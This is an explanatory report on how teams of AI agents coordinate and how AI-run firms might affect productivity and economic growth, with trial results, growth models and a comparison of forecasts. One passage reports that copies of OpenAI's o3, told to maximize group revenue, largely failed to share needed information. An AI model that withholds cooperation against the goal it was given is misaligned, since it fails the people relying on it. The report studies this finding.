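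A larger trial used one program, the document converter pandoc. A single agent passed 33.89% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.94% and 1,024 agents passed 55.06%.

More agents produce more output, but much less per agent-hour. The researchers started the agents gradually, so the team of 128 put in about 117 times as many agent-hours as the single agent. It passed 49% more tests, which means it used roughly 80 times as many agent-hours per passed test.

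That comparison is somewhat unfair to the team, because the remaining tests are probably harder and a single agent might never pass them. The team was also much faster. On pandoc, the 128-agent team was past 30% after half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started. Eight agents took an hour and a half to reach 30%, and a single agent hadn't reached it after two hours. A customer who needs the work today might pay for that speed.

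The agents also developed routines that nobody had given them. In the 128-agent team, two agents agreed on a procedure for testing and merging each other's code, and other agents began to use it. Agents revised it after some failures. The routine spread within hours, whereas in the human call centre experiment, good methods hadn't spread between colleagues until the researchers arranged meetings. But the trial stopped after six hours and didn't test whether a new team would do better if it started with the routine.

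### The coordination share in agent teams

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) measured how much time agents spend on coordination. They trained a model to work in teams where a lead agent can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. Coordination included messages, hiring, shared documents and reading other agents' records. On long software and betting tasks, coordination took 12% of the team's working time with one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight.

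To understand why the share rises, suppose that every contact between two agents takes up a fraction c of each one's time. If all n agents in a team talk to each other, each has n − 1 contacts, so:

Coordination share with full communication = c × (n − 1)

In a reporting tree, every agent except the one at the top reports to one superior. That makes n − 1 links in total. Each link takes time from two agents, and the team has n agents to share the burden, so:

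Coordination share in a reporting tree = 2c × (n − 1) / n

If each contact takes 5% of an agent's time, a team of nine agents in full communication spends 40% of its time on contacts, because each agent has eight. A tree has only eight links in total, each taking 5% of two agents' time, so the team spends about 9% of its time on contacts.

The gap grows with team size. At 21 agents, full communication would take up every agent's entire day. Productive time would peak at 10 or 11 agents, who together would do the work of 5.5 undistracted ones. In the tree, the share of time spent communicating never goes above 2c, or 10%, so each additional agent adds to output. Whether an AI-run organization can grow very large therefore depends a lot on which formula is closer to the truth.

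Zarov and colleagues fitted both formulas to their data, choosing the best value of c for each:

| Agents, including the lead | Full communication (c = 0.048) | Reporting tree (c = 0.162) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| 8 | 34% | 28% | 30% |
| 9 | 38% | 29% | 29% |

The tree fits much better. If it also held for larger teams, coordination would level off at about 32% of working time. That would support forecasts that AI-run organizations can grow without limit, but it is a long extrapolation from nine agents. In the larger teams tested, specialists also spent far more time coordinating with each other than with the lead agent, which doesn't fit a pure tree.

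The measurement also depends on what counts as coordination. Counting work on shared documents as ordinary work lowered the average agent's coordination share from 21% to 12.5% and shrank the tree's advantage over full communication. The lead agent decided how many specialists to hire, so harder tasks may have led to both bigger teams and more discussion.

Some coordination is useful. Teams that did almost none scored below average, and so did teams that spent more than 40% of their time on it. Small teams did best when they spent 5–15% of their time coordinating, and larger teams when they spent 15–20%, which is well below the 30% that teams with eight specialists typically spent.

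### How output grows with the team

Zarov and colleagues also found that the lines of code a team wrote grew as the number of specialists raised to the power 0.41. Doubling the specialists therefore raised code output by about a third, and going from one to eight multiplied it by about 2.3. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, which allow many different approaches, and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed target, such as rebuilding a software library to a given specification.

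The researchers warn that these numbers may be too low because they counted the specialists but not the lead agent, which also works. Going from one specialist to eight raises the number of agents 4.5 times, from two to nine, so output exactly proportional to the number of agents would give a power of only about 0.73. By that standard, growth on the open-ended tasks was quite close to proportional, while growth on the fixed tasks fell far short. Lines of code are also a crude measure, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

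Test scores are a better guide to the quality of the work. Across 16 benchmarks, a team with eight specialists scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average than a single agent. The biggest gains were on work that divides easily. The score on one test of professional tasks rose from 21% to 37%, but scores fell on two of the three coding benchmarks.

The team also used far more computing. A single agent made to write as much as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the team's gains on the tests where the team had been ahead. Eight agents that worked separately, with a ninth run of the model choosing the best answer, scored about as well as the team on average. The researchers calculated that the team took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount.

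Most of the benefit of organizing agents in this trial was therefore speed. If computing is the main cost, working faster does little to raise TFP. A firm could still win customers by being faster, and a large team might finish work that would take a single agent months.

Two of the benchmarks resemble running a business, and neither showed clearly whether teams do better than a single agent. In a simulated start-up, a single agent finished with $1.25 million on average. Teams with up to two specialists finished with $1.18 million, those with up to four with $1.04 million, and those with up to eight with $1.44 million. In a betting test, the single agent lost 4% of its money and the eight-specialist team lost 23%. Each team size had only 15 runs on the first test and 10 on the second, so luck could explain much of the difference.

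### When no agent has all the information

Every agent in the Microsoft trial could examine the whole program. In a real company, different people start with different information. A cashier, for example, knows things the buyer doesn't. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange messages until they all had the right answer. An easy task was to find the largest number any agent held, while a hard one was to sort all the numbers, for which an agent may need data from every other agent.

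The researchers compared each team with a single agent that had all the data. With the model they analysed in most detail, two agents lost 15% of the single agent's success rate on the easiest group of tasks and 49% on the hardest, where the single agent succeeded 80% of the time and the pair 41%. With 50 agents, the loss was 46% on the easiest group, 80% on the middle one and 100% on the hardest.

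The agents were quite good at contacting the right colleagues but often failed to combine what they had learned. In one run, a team of 100 agents submitted 12 different answers to the same sum-like calculation. The trials used open-weight models from 2025, and today's models are much better, so the exact losses are out of date. The problem of combining information may shrink more slowly. In a chain of AI-run bakeries, for example, each shop would have different information, and someone would have to put it together.

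Copies of one model also don't automatically help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a game where each needed information that others had. They instructed every copy to maximize the group's revenue, and sharing carried no penalty. Copies of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while copies of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%.

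To find out why, the researchers made the game answer every request automatically. The o3 agents then reached 95%, so they knew how to play and had been failing to share. A small bonus for sharing helped models with this problem. These are also 2025 models, but the result gives forecasters reason to doubt that an organization made of copies would have no conflicts of interest, because copies with the same weights and instructions still needed an incentive to share.

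Researchers don't agree on how to organize agents either. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) arranged agents like a company, with separate layers for planning, doing and checking. This layered team beat a team of equals in seven of nine comparisons and used 46–79% fewer tokens, but it used 4 to 22 times as many as a single agent.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found that agents that worked in a fixed order and chose their own roles scored 14% higher than agents under a central coordinator. On simple tasks, quality stayed flat as teams grew from 64 to 256 agents. About 45% of the agents in the largest team chose to do nothing, which saved money.

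If nobody knows the best way to organize agents, some AI-run organizations will probably find better ways than others. Productivity gaps could then appear among them for the same reason they appear among human firms, even if they all rent the same model.

### Large projects with a built-in check

The largest reported team of agents worked on mathematics. According to Zarov and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

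Mathematics suits large teams of agents partly because they can check much of the work quickly. A program called a proof checker, which has no equivalent in managing a café, can accept or reject each step of a formal proof. Agents therefore don't have to trust their colleagues or spend much time discussing their work, which should keep the coordination share down. Proofs also split into many pieces that different agents can work on at once.

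Human researchers at OpenAI did some of the managing, though. They chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. They didn't try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the size of the team mattered.

Zarov and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic gave a team of 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents only messaging tools to organize themselves with. On tasks that involved writing proofs for a proof checker, about a dozen agents became deputies between the lead agent and the rest. On a task about a knowledge base, no such middle layer formed. Anthropic also tried teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores rose with team size, but by less and less.

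Work can hit bottlenecks even when its results can be checked. Zarov and colleagues also mention a project in which 16 agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Adding agents stopped helping when they all got stuck on the same bug.

In its documentation, OpenAI recommends using several agents when a task splits into independent pieces, and warns against it when the agents would often have to change the same data. A shop's manager, buyer and bookkeeper all depend on one stock list and one bank balance, so running a business may be closer to the work OpenAI warns about than to a long proof.

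### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a trial that copies a successful AI-run business and measures whether the copy performs as well. Anthropic's office shop came closest when it expanded to New York and London, but Anthropic published only the combined profit of all the locations. Andon Labs' store and café don't provide such a test either, because they sell different things in different countries and neither has a published profit to reproduce.

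A useful trial would start with an AI-run shop that had made a steady profit for a year. The owner would open 20 more shops in similar places. Ten would get a full copy of the original agent's instructions, notes and supplier records, and the other ten would get the same model with only a basic description of the job. If daily sales vary by about 20%, as in the earlier bakery example, a month is enough to detect a 10% difference between two otherwise identical shops. Real sites differ in other ways, so the trial needs 20 of them.

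If the full copies did as well as the original from the start and the others took months to catch up, that would be good evidence that an AI-run organization can reproduce its know-how and use it to keep a lead. If both groups did equally well, the skill would come from the model itself, which any rival could rent. If all 20 did worse than the original, the original's profits probably came from something software can't copy, such as a good location.

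## Growth models and forecasts: from firm-level gains to the whole economy

If someone ran the trial with 20 new shops and the full copies did as well as the original from the first day, economists would know that an AI-run organization can reproduce itself, but not how much faster a country would grow as a result. The effect on growth depends on how far behind other firms are, how quickly the copies spread, and how much of the cost of production AI can cut. Simple arithmetic gives a rough limit for each.

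### If every firm caught up

A very generous assumption about copying is that every firm reaches the productivity of today's 90th percentile. If log productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.254, as in the Price equation example, the 90th percentile is 0.326 above the middle firm. That standard deviation matches the log gap of 0.651 in US manufacturing.

Average productivity is 0.254² / 2 = 0.032 above the middle firm's in logs, because a few very productive firms pull the average up. If all firms are the same size, moving each of them to the 90th percentile multiplies average productivity by e^(0.326 − 0.032) ≈ 1.34, a gain of 34%. The gain is 36% if firms in the top tenth keep their lead instead of dropping to that level. The earlier selection example gave a larger gain, 56%, mainly because new units there inherited the average lead of the whole top tenth, while here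 firms only reach its lower edge.

This is a level effect, so it raises growth only until the full gain is reached. Spread over ten years, it adds about 3 percentage points a year, which would more than double a growth rate of 2%. Spread over thirty years, it adds 1 point a year.

The gain is much smaller under less generous assumptions. Correcting for errors in business records, as Bils and colleagues did, reduces it to 17–22%. If every firm closed only a quarter of its gap, the share that survey researchers attribute to management, the gain would be about 7%, or 0.7% a year for a decade. All these figures assume that the rest of the economy has gaps like those in manufacturing.

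### If AI-run firms outgrew everyone else

Suppose that AI-run firms produce 1% of output and grow 30% a year, while all other firms grow 2%. The ratio of AI-run firms' output to other firms' output rises by a factor of 1.30 / 1.02 = 1.27 a year. It has to rise 99-fold, from 1/99 to 1, for AI-run firms to produce half of all output, which takes ln(99) / ln(1.27), or about 19 years.

The effect on total growth depends on how the AI-run firms grow. The third column of the table below assumes that everything they produce is extra. The last column assumes that they expand only by taking over other firms' workers, machines and customers, and that they produce 25% more with the same workers and machines, as the east bakery does.

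| Year | AI-run firms' share of output, if their output is extra | Total growth, if their output is extra | Total growth, if they take over other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 28% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| 19 | 50% | 16% | 6% |

In the takeover case, AI-run firms run out of other firms to absorb after about 20 years. The economy is then 25% larger than it would otherwise have been, and growth goes back to 2%. AI-run firms grow 30% a year in both cases, so their first decade looks quite similar, but the national accounts for that decade look very different.

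Which case is more realistic depends on what the firms need. An AI-run software company mostly needs computers, and manufacturers can build more of them, while an AI-run bakery needs staff who would otherwise work somewhere else.

The 30% is also an assumption. At the Cheesecake Factory's growth rate of 9% a year, AI-run firms would need 69 years to reach half of output.

### The costs that AI can't cut

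Suppose AI can reduce four fifths of an economy's costs without limit but cannot reduce the remaining fifth, and producers need the inputs in fixed proportions. If AI makes the first part x times cheaper, the cost of a unit of output falls from 1 to 0.2 + 0.8 / x. When x is 10, the unit cost is 0.28, so output is about 3.6 times cheaper. Even if x is infinite, the unit cost is still 0.2, so it falls at most fivefold.

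The costs AI can't reduce also make up a growing share of the total. After the tenfold cut, they are 0.2 out of 0.28, or 71%.

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because buyers usually shift somewhat towards what has become cheap. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is 0 if buyers never shift and 1 if they shift just enough to keep spending the same share of their money on each input. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 for the tasks that make up the economy, and note that estimates range from below 1 to above it. This choice has an enormous effect on the ceiling:

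| AI cuts four fifths of costs to | Output is cheaper by a factor of: fixed proportions | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| A hundredth | 4.8 | 12.8 | 40 |
| Zero | 5 | 25 | No limit |

How much a bottleneck limits growth depends on its size and the available substitutes. If bottlenecks cover a fifth of costs and the proportions are fixed, the ceiling is a fivefold gain, or 5.5% a year over thirty years. Anyone who expects bottlenecks to keep growth ordinary has to argue that they cover far more than a fifth of costs. If they cover half, again in fixed proportions, the ceiling is a twofold gain, or 2.3% a year over the same period.

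For a single firm, the share of costs that can't be cut is often larger than that. The bread factory in the census form example spent $3 million of its $10 million in costs on labour. If AI did all of that work for free, the bread would be 30% cheaper to make. The flour would get cheaper only if AI also changed farms and mills, which is why a firm can't avoid bottlenecks by copying itself.

### Growth from imitation

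In these three calculations, copying better firms gives a one-time gain, but in some growth models copying can sustain growth. In *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014), Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll described an economy that grows forever although nobody invents anything. People divide their time between producing and looking for better ideas. Searchers occasionally meet someone at random and adopt that person's method if it is more productive.

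In a simple version where everyone searches equally, the long-run growth rate is

growth = α × θ

where α is the number of such meetings per person per year, and θ measures how thick the upper tail of the productivity distribution is. If α is 0.1, each person gets one chance to learn every ten years. If θ is 0.2, people with twice the productivity are 32 times as rare. Growth is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% a year.

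In this model, if AI doubled the rate of meetings, growth would double to 4% and stay there. The gaps between firms sustain growth because the tail of the productivity distribution never ends, so there is always someone better to copy.

A real industry has a best firm, which was about 2.3 times as productive as the average in the earlier example of 1,000 firms. If only that firm has the best method at first and others pick it up through the same kind of chance meetings, half of the industry would have it after ln(999) / α years. That is 69 years if α is 0.1, and about eight months if AI makes copying a hundred times faster. Growth from copying would be very fast for a year or so, then stop because there would be nothing left to imitate. When the stock of good practice is finite, faster copying brings the same total gain sooner.

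In *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (2014), Jesse Perla and Christopher Tonetti model imitation as a business decision. Each firm either produces with its current method or gives up that output to draw a new method from those that producing firms use. Only the least productive firms search, since they have the least to lose. Their improvement gives later searchers a better pool to draw from, but they aren't compensated for this, so firms search less than would be best for the economy. Search is too low in Lucas and Moll's model for the same reason.

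AI could make such a search easier, for example by giving a weak firm a competent account of how good firms work. But in the model, a firm can use a better method as soon as it finds one. The Indian mills and the weaker Kenyan businesses are reasons to doubt that assumption, since neither could simply put good advice to use.

AI could also reduce imitation. If AI-run organizations guard their know-how, as Patel expects, α falls for other firms, and in an imitation model the economy would slow down once the leader finished expanding.

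### Growth through automation and new ideas

Most economists in this debate start from the bottleneck model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In this model, output requires many tasks that substitute poorly for each other. Machines do some, people do the rest, and automation moves tasks from people to machines.

Suppose machines are plentiful and the tasks have to come in fixed proportions, so that the tasks people still do hold back everything else. If automation halves the number of those tasks, there are twice as many workers for each one left, and output doubles. If it takes over 2% of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year. More generally:

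growth ≈ share of remaining human tasks automated each year / (1 − elasticity of substitution)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year is enough for 2% growth, while 10% growth would require automating 5% a year. Steady automation can therefore continue for a century without growth speeding up, which is roughly what happened with electricity and computers. A long list of newly automated tasks isn't evidence of acceleration by itself.

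If no human tasks remain, however, output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output, and labor no longer limits growth. Aghion and colleagues also considered AI that automates research, so that new ideas make it easier to find further ideas. Under some assumptions, the growth rate then rises without limit, or output even becomes infinite in a finite time. Economists call these cases singularities. Infinite output is not a literal forecast, but these cases show that the development to watch for is automation of the last essential tasks in production or research.

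Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues estimate how much research contributes to growth when the last tasks are not automated. In their model, new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, and research still needs physical work such as experiments. In their most extreme scenario, research gets about 32% more resources by 2030 because the economy is 32% larger. This would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but only by 0.6% by 2030, because discoveries take decades to accumulate. They note that their figure is probably too low because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

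In the imitation models, copying AI-run firms would speed up imitation without changing the supply of new ideas. In the bottleneck model, it would help to the extent that the copied firms automate tasks that people still do elsewhere. An AI-run bakery that merely wins customers with better advertising would have neither effect.

### Forecasts built from shares of tasks

The best known low forecast is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It multiplies four numbers to get AI's effect on TFP: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, the fraction of those where firms will find it profitable, the cost saving on each, and labour's share of the value added. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets Acemoglu's inputs beside those of two later papers:

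| | Acemoglu (2024) | Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving (logs for Korinek) | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
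| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by a factor of about ten, although they use the same formula. No single input explains the difference. The second row covers diffusion, and replacing only Acemoglu's 23% with 50% would raise the gain from 0.66% to about 1.4%. In Korinek's extreme scenario, where AI can do half of the economy's tasks, cutting its use from 60% of occasions to the modest scenario's 20% would reduce the gain by two thirds, to about 5%.

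GDP rises more than TFP in these scenarios because firms also add capital to carry out the automated tasks. By the start of 2030, GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, and in the extreme scenario it is growing 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues present these as scenarios rather than predictions and attach no probabilities to them. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI.

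All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with firms using AI in 10% of the cases where it could help. They diverge almost entirely after 2027, so no one can tell from today's statistics which is closest to the truth. The economists set their 2030 figures below the recent pace of adoption of the leading models, partly because earlier technologies spread much more slowly.

The model doesn't include differences in how well firms adopt AI, which Korinek and colleagues list as something to add, but its diffusion figures can still be used to test the idea of runaway firms. Suppose AI use spread only because firms that use AI for everything outgrew the others, and that these firms started with 10% of the market, far more than AI-run organizations have now. If all other firms grew 2% a year, the AI firms would have to grow about 29% a year to match the modest scenario, 70% to match the substantial one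 and 115% to match the extreme one. Firms growing 30% a year, as in the second calculation, would therefore produce only modest change by 2030. Faster change would require ordinary firms to adopt AI as well, and they still face the old barriers to diffusion.

The public is more optimistic than one might expect from these numbers. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and the median answers implied GDP about 8% higher by 2030. About 19% thought AI could already run a small online business with no employees as well as a skilled professional could, and 52% thought it would be able to by 2030.

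### What has happened since the low forecast

Acemoglu's 2024 forecast of a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years is only about 0.07% a year. It was made before AI agents could do long tasks, and AI can now do far more. In a survey of US executives, the more cautious of two estimates of AI's effect on revenue per worker is 0.6% for 2025 alone. Revenue per worker isn't the same as TFP, and executives can be wrong, but the forecast looks too low.

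National statistics don't settle how far firm-level gains from AI will raise growth across the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth was small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably came from developments before generative AI spread. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, when most firms were not using AI intensively, if at all.

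The changing views of Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, show how finely balanced the evidence is. According to Imas, Furman had doubted that AI was visible in the productivity figures, but accepted in early 2026 that it might be contributing, after revised data showed labour productivity growing 2.8% in a year. By November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman called the signs "debatable and not large".

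Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, said in September that labour productivity could grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster if current models and current ways of using them spread through the economy over ten years (Zhao, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). Diffusion alone could therefore leave productivity about 20% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

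### Why some expect decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will diffuse slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very fast, they argue, but adoption moves only as fast as people, organizations and laws change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan defended this view against the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in Limitless' *AI DEBATE*, arguing that AI is powerful but will reshape society slowly.

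Evidence from the Indian mills and the US factories that adopted industrial AI supports much of this. But these were existing organizations that had to change, and a new AI-run organization could skip that step. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is probably that new entrants also need customers, permits and buildings. American chains took decades to spread even though they had a method that worked.

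Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect rapid progress in AI but doubt that growth will follow at the same speed. They think growth above 10% a year in the next 10–15 years is extremely unlikely, and that 4–5% would be a more reasonable baseline. They are arguing against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10–15% a year; the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested 30% or more; and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who has suggested an economy that doubles every year some time in the 2030s.

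Moll and Imas advise thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that becomes twice as rich in 15 years has grown 4.7% a year. One that grows 16.6% a year becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30, so double-digit growth is a much stranger claim than it sounds. By comparison, closing the whole productivity gap with the 90th percentile within 15 years would add only about 2% a year, for a total of about 4% with ordinary growth.

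They accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once automation removes labour as a bottleneck. But automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, people would have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap, somebody would have to buy the output and invest to produce it, AI would have to avoid causing destructive cyber incidents, and it would have to automate research, all at once. AI-run firms that copy themselves would mostly help with the automation, and would not make people want more of the goods that become cheap.

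Moll and Imas have also bet money that US real GDP per person will grow less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a weaker claim than their argument, because growth of 12% would refute the argument but they would still win the bet.

### Why some expect an explosion

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models growth as a feedback loop. As the research group Epoch AI describes it, investment pays for more computing power, which trains and runs more capable AI. The AI automates more tasks, the economy grows, and investors have more to spend. The core loop has no separate step in which firms slowly learn to use what they can buy, so computing power largely takes the place that management has in the studies of firms.

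Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, presented GATE as a way to bridge the two camps, one expecting less than 2% growth from AI over ten years and the other more than 30% growth a year. Its default forecast is closer to the second camp's. According to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the podcast Empiricrafting in which two economists go through the paper, the default settings give 23% growth for the world economy in 2027, compared with about 3% in a normal year. Users can change the settings, so much lower growth in 2027 would be evidence against the default timing more than against the idea of the loop, but it would suggest that something slows the loop down.

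Patel's recent change of mind concerns the supply of ideas. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After AI's series of results in mathematics, Patel now thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. AI research resembles mathematics in that researchers can quickly check whether an idea works. Patel also cites METR, which concluded in November that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to Anthropic's use of AI.

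Patel gave no figure for economic growth, and the step from better AI to growth is the main source of doubt in most of the models. Patel pointed out to critics that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and the coding tasks that AI does best are a small part of that. If AI made the entire sector free and nothing else changed, the economy's output would become about 1% cheaper. Patel's case therefore depends on narrow progress in AI research leading to AI that can do everything else, including managing a café.

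Erdil, who helped to build GATE, doubts the speed of that process. In the November discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil said the main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep making AI research more efficient with the same computers and roughly the same data. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance in the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. The bottleneck question applies here too. If computing power and data are essential and AI can't quickly get more of them, they limit what cleverer researchers can achieve, just as having four ovens limits a bakery's output.

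Erdil has also moved towards earlier dates. Patel headed the opening of a 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu "AGI will take another 3 decades", which implies a date around 2055. Erdil's current median is 2040.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year. The experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

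### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Assumption about diffusion | Growth figure | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Firms use AI for 23% of the tasks it can affect within ten years | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years | A clear TFP gain from AI of more than 1% before 2034 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | The same, but 50% | TFP 6.8% higher after ten years | A gain below about 2% by 2034, despite wide use |
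| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Organizations and laws take decades to adapt | None | AI-run firms taking over several ordinary industries within a few years |
| GATE, default run, 2025 | No separate delay in adoption | 23% world growth in 2027 | World growth anywhere near its usual 3% in 2027 |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | Firms use AI in 20%, 40% or 60% of possible cases by 2030 | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher by 2030 | Use reaching 40–60% with little change in GDP |
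| Moll and Imas, 2026 | Automation reaches the economy slowly and unevenly | 4–5% a year more reasonable than 10% | Growth above 10% in a rich country by about 2040 |
| Karger and colleagues, median, 2026 | Not stated | 2.5% a year | Growth well above 3% for several years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts could learn any job | None | No such AI by the end of 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Computers and data limit the pace | None | Ten years of AI progress within six months on the same hardware, before 2030 |

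GATE's default run can be tested first, because statisticians will have a first estimate of 2027 world growth early in 2028. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues will begin to diverge at about the same time. The slow forecasts are harder to test, because ordinary growth in any given year is consistent both with AI never doing much for GDP and with AI-run firms still being at 1% of output and doubling every two and a half years. In the second calculation, these two cases differ by only 0.3 percentage points of growth at the start, which is less than the usual revisions to GDP. AI-run firms' share of sales, and whether those sales are new or taken from rivals, would give a much earlier signal than the growth rate.
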